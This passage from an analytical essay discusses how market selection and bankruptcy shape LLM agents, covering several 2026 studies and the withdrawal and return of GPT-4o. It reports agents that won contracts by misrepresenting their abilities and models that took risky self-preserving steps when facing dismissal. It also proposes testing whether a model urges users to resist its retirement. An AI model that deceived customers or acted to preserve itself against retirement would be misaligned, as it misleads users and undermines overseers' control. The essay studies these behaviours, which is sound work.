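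Agents that wrote less made more mistakes because they did not work through the problem, so inaccuracy spread along with brevity, even though wrong answers did not help any agent survive. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

A wish to survive cannot explain the result, because neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had information about the payments or the possibility of bankruptcy. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback. This is good evidence for Alchian's point that selection can spread behavior that favors survival even when nobody is trying to survive. These limits also meant that the agents could not have adjusted on their own if the payments had changed. Pilgrim and colleagues did not move evolved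 agents from one market to the other, but an agent instructed to stay silent would presumably have kept answering badly until the fines bankrupted it.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what earned money. An agent that was wrong nine times out of ten still earned its full fee, which customers would tolerate only if they did not check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people can't check or don't bother. They also used only one model and one kind of task. In Blume and Easley's models, one agent's success changed the prices that others received, but that could not happen here because the agents did not trade.

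In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) let agents pay one another and used bankruptcy to improve a team. At each step of a task, agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward for completing the task, so an agent can make money by doing work that others find useful. Every agent also pays rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It then adds modified copies of rich agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones.

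On a set of financial research questions, the full system answered 52.5 percent correctly on average. The score fell to 33.5 percent without the modified copies of rich agents and to 26 percent without the correction of failed agents, so copying successes and correcting failures both seem to have mattered. Correcting a failed agent in light of its mistakes is closer to adaptation than to selection. The gains were also less reliable than the best results suggest. On mathematics problems, a population of weak agents scored 57 percent in its best run but averaged 43.9 percent, while a single agent without their restrictions scored 51.9 percent.

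Being useful helped agents persist in this system because it earned them money. Each agent's bid stayed fixed after it entered, so strategic bidding does not explain their success. There is some evidence that what the population acquired was useful in new conditions, since it started with easy mathematics problems and later improved on harder ones too.

Bankruptcy can also remove the competition that selection depends on. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five firms run by language models sold the same good for 365 simulated days. When Gemini 3 Flash ran them, they cut prices below cost until most had gone bankrupt, and the only firm left then charged 3.42 times the unit cost. Firms could close in this simulation, but survivors were not copied, so no trait could spread to new firms. Continued evolution would also require inexact copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied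 very small models that reproduce with errors and found that traits under selection adapted while others drifted.

### Similar behavior without selection

Agents can also learn profitable behavior without any of them disappearing. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and won more of them by misrepresenting their abilities. Pilgrim and colleagues note that these agents changed by thinking about their results and rewriting their own instructions, not through selection across a population. Their deception rate was already above 84 percent before they could rewrite anything, so competition may have made their deception more effective but did not create it.

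Training can also produce behavior that looks like a drive to survive. Most of the models in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) took risky steps to preserve themselves when they faced dismissal, and *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world reproduced without being told to. The models may have learned such behavior from human writing. Anyone who finds it in a commercial system therefore has to check whether the model already behaved that way before the market affected it.

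### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style.

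On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13. This time it kept to its plan, although developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that newer models had improved and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all users, it includes the many without a paid plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in twenty had a paid plan, then 2 percent of those who could choose the model did so each day.

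The protests probably gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT, but attachment was only part of the reason. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main causes of the opposition. Some users had built the model into their work, and many had come to see it as a companion. Their complaints then became protest when they lost the choice of model. OpenAI also said that subscribers had asked for more time to move uses such as creative work to other models. This kind of difficulty in switching, which also arose with the incompatible record format in the earlier example, can prolong the use of a model with no emotional appeal.

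The choice between GPT-4o and its rivals was also not a simple market choice, because OpenAI made each decision. Most users moved to newer models that OpenAI offered them, while a small group persuaded the company to keep GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI also routinely retires popular models. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, even though it had cited their improvements as a reason for retiring GPT-4o.

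There is little evidence that the traits that attached people to GPT-4o spread to its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", although its title suggests they may have been wrong about what was missing. OpenAI also limited GPT-4o's role in the conversations where attachment was likely to be strongest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI executive Nick Turley said in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a chat about sensitive and emotional topics.

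Some of GPT-4o's appeal may have survived in another form. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) mentions that the GPT-5 series has more personality controls for adjusting a model's style. A trait that used to come with one model's weights could then persist as a setting. Researchers could test this by giving the same conversations to GPT-4o and its successors and asking people to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would also need OpenAI's records to learn whether the company had copied the trait because users liked it.

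All of this could have happened without GPT-4o wanting to stay in service. Training it to please users could have given it a style that they later defended. The style would have helped the model persist by accident, and there is no sign that the model would have changed its style if something else had begun to keep models in use. To test whether the model had a goal of staying in service, researchers could tell it in some conversations that OpenAI is about to retire it, and in others that OpenAI is about to retire a different model. If it were much more likely to encourage users to protest its own retirement, that would be evidence of such a goal, or at least of a learned habit of defending itself.

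A developer could test the market's role more directly by randomly assigning customers to one of two versions of a model that differ only in how warmly they write, and recording how long customers keep using each. If the warmer version kept more customers, the developer would know that warmth helps a model stay in use. It could then train successors from both versions without rewarding warmth again, and see whether the successors still differed in warmth.
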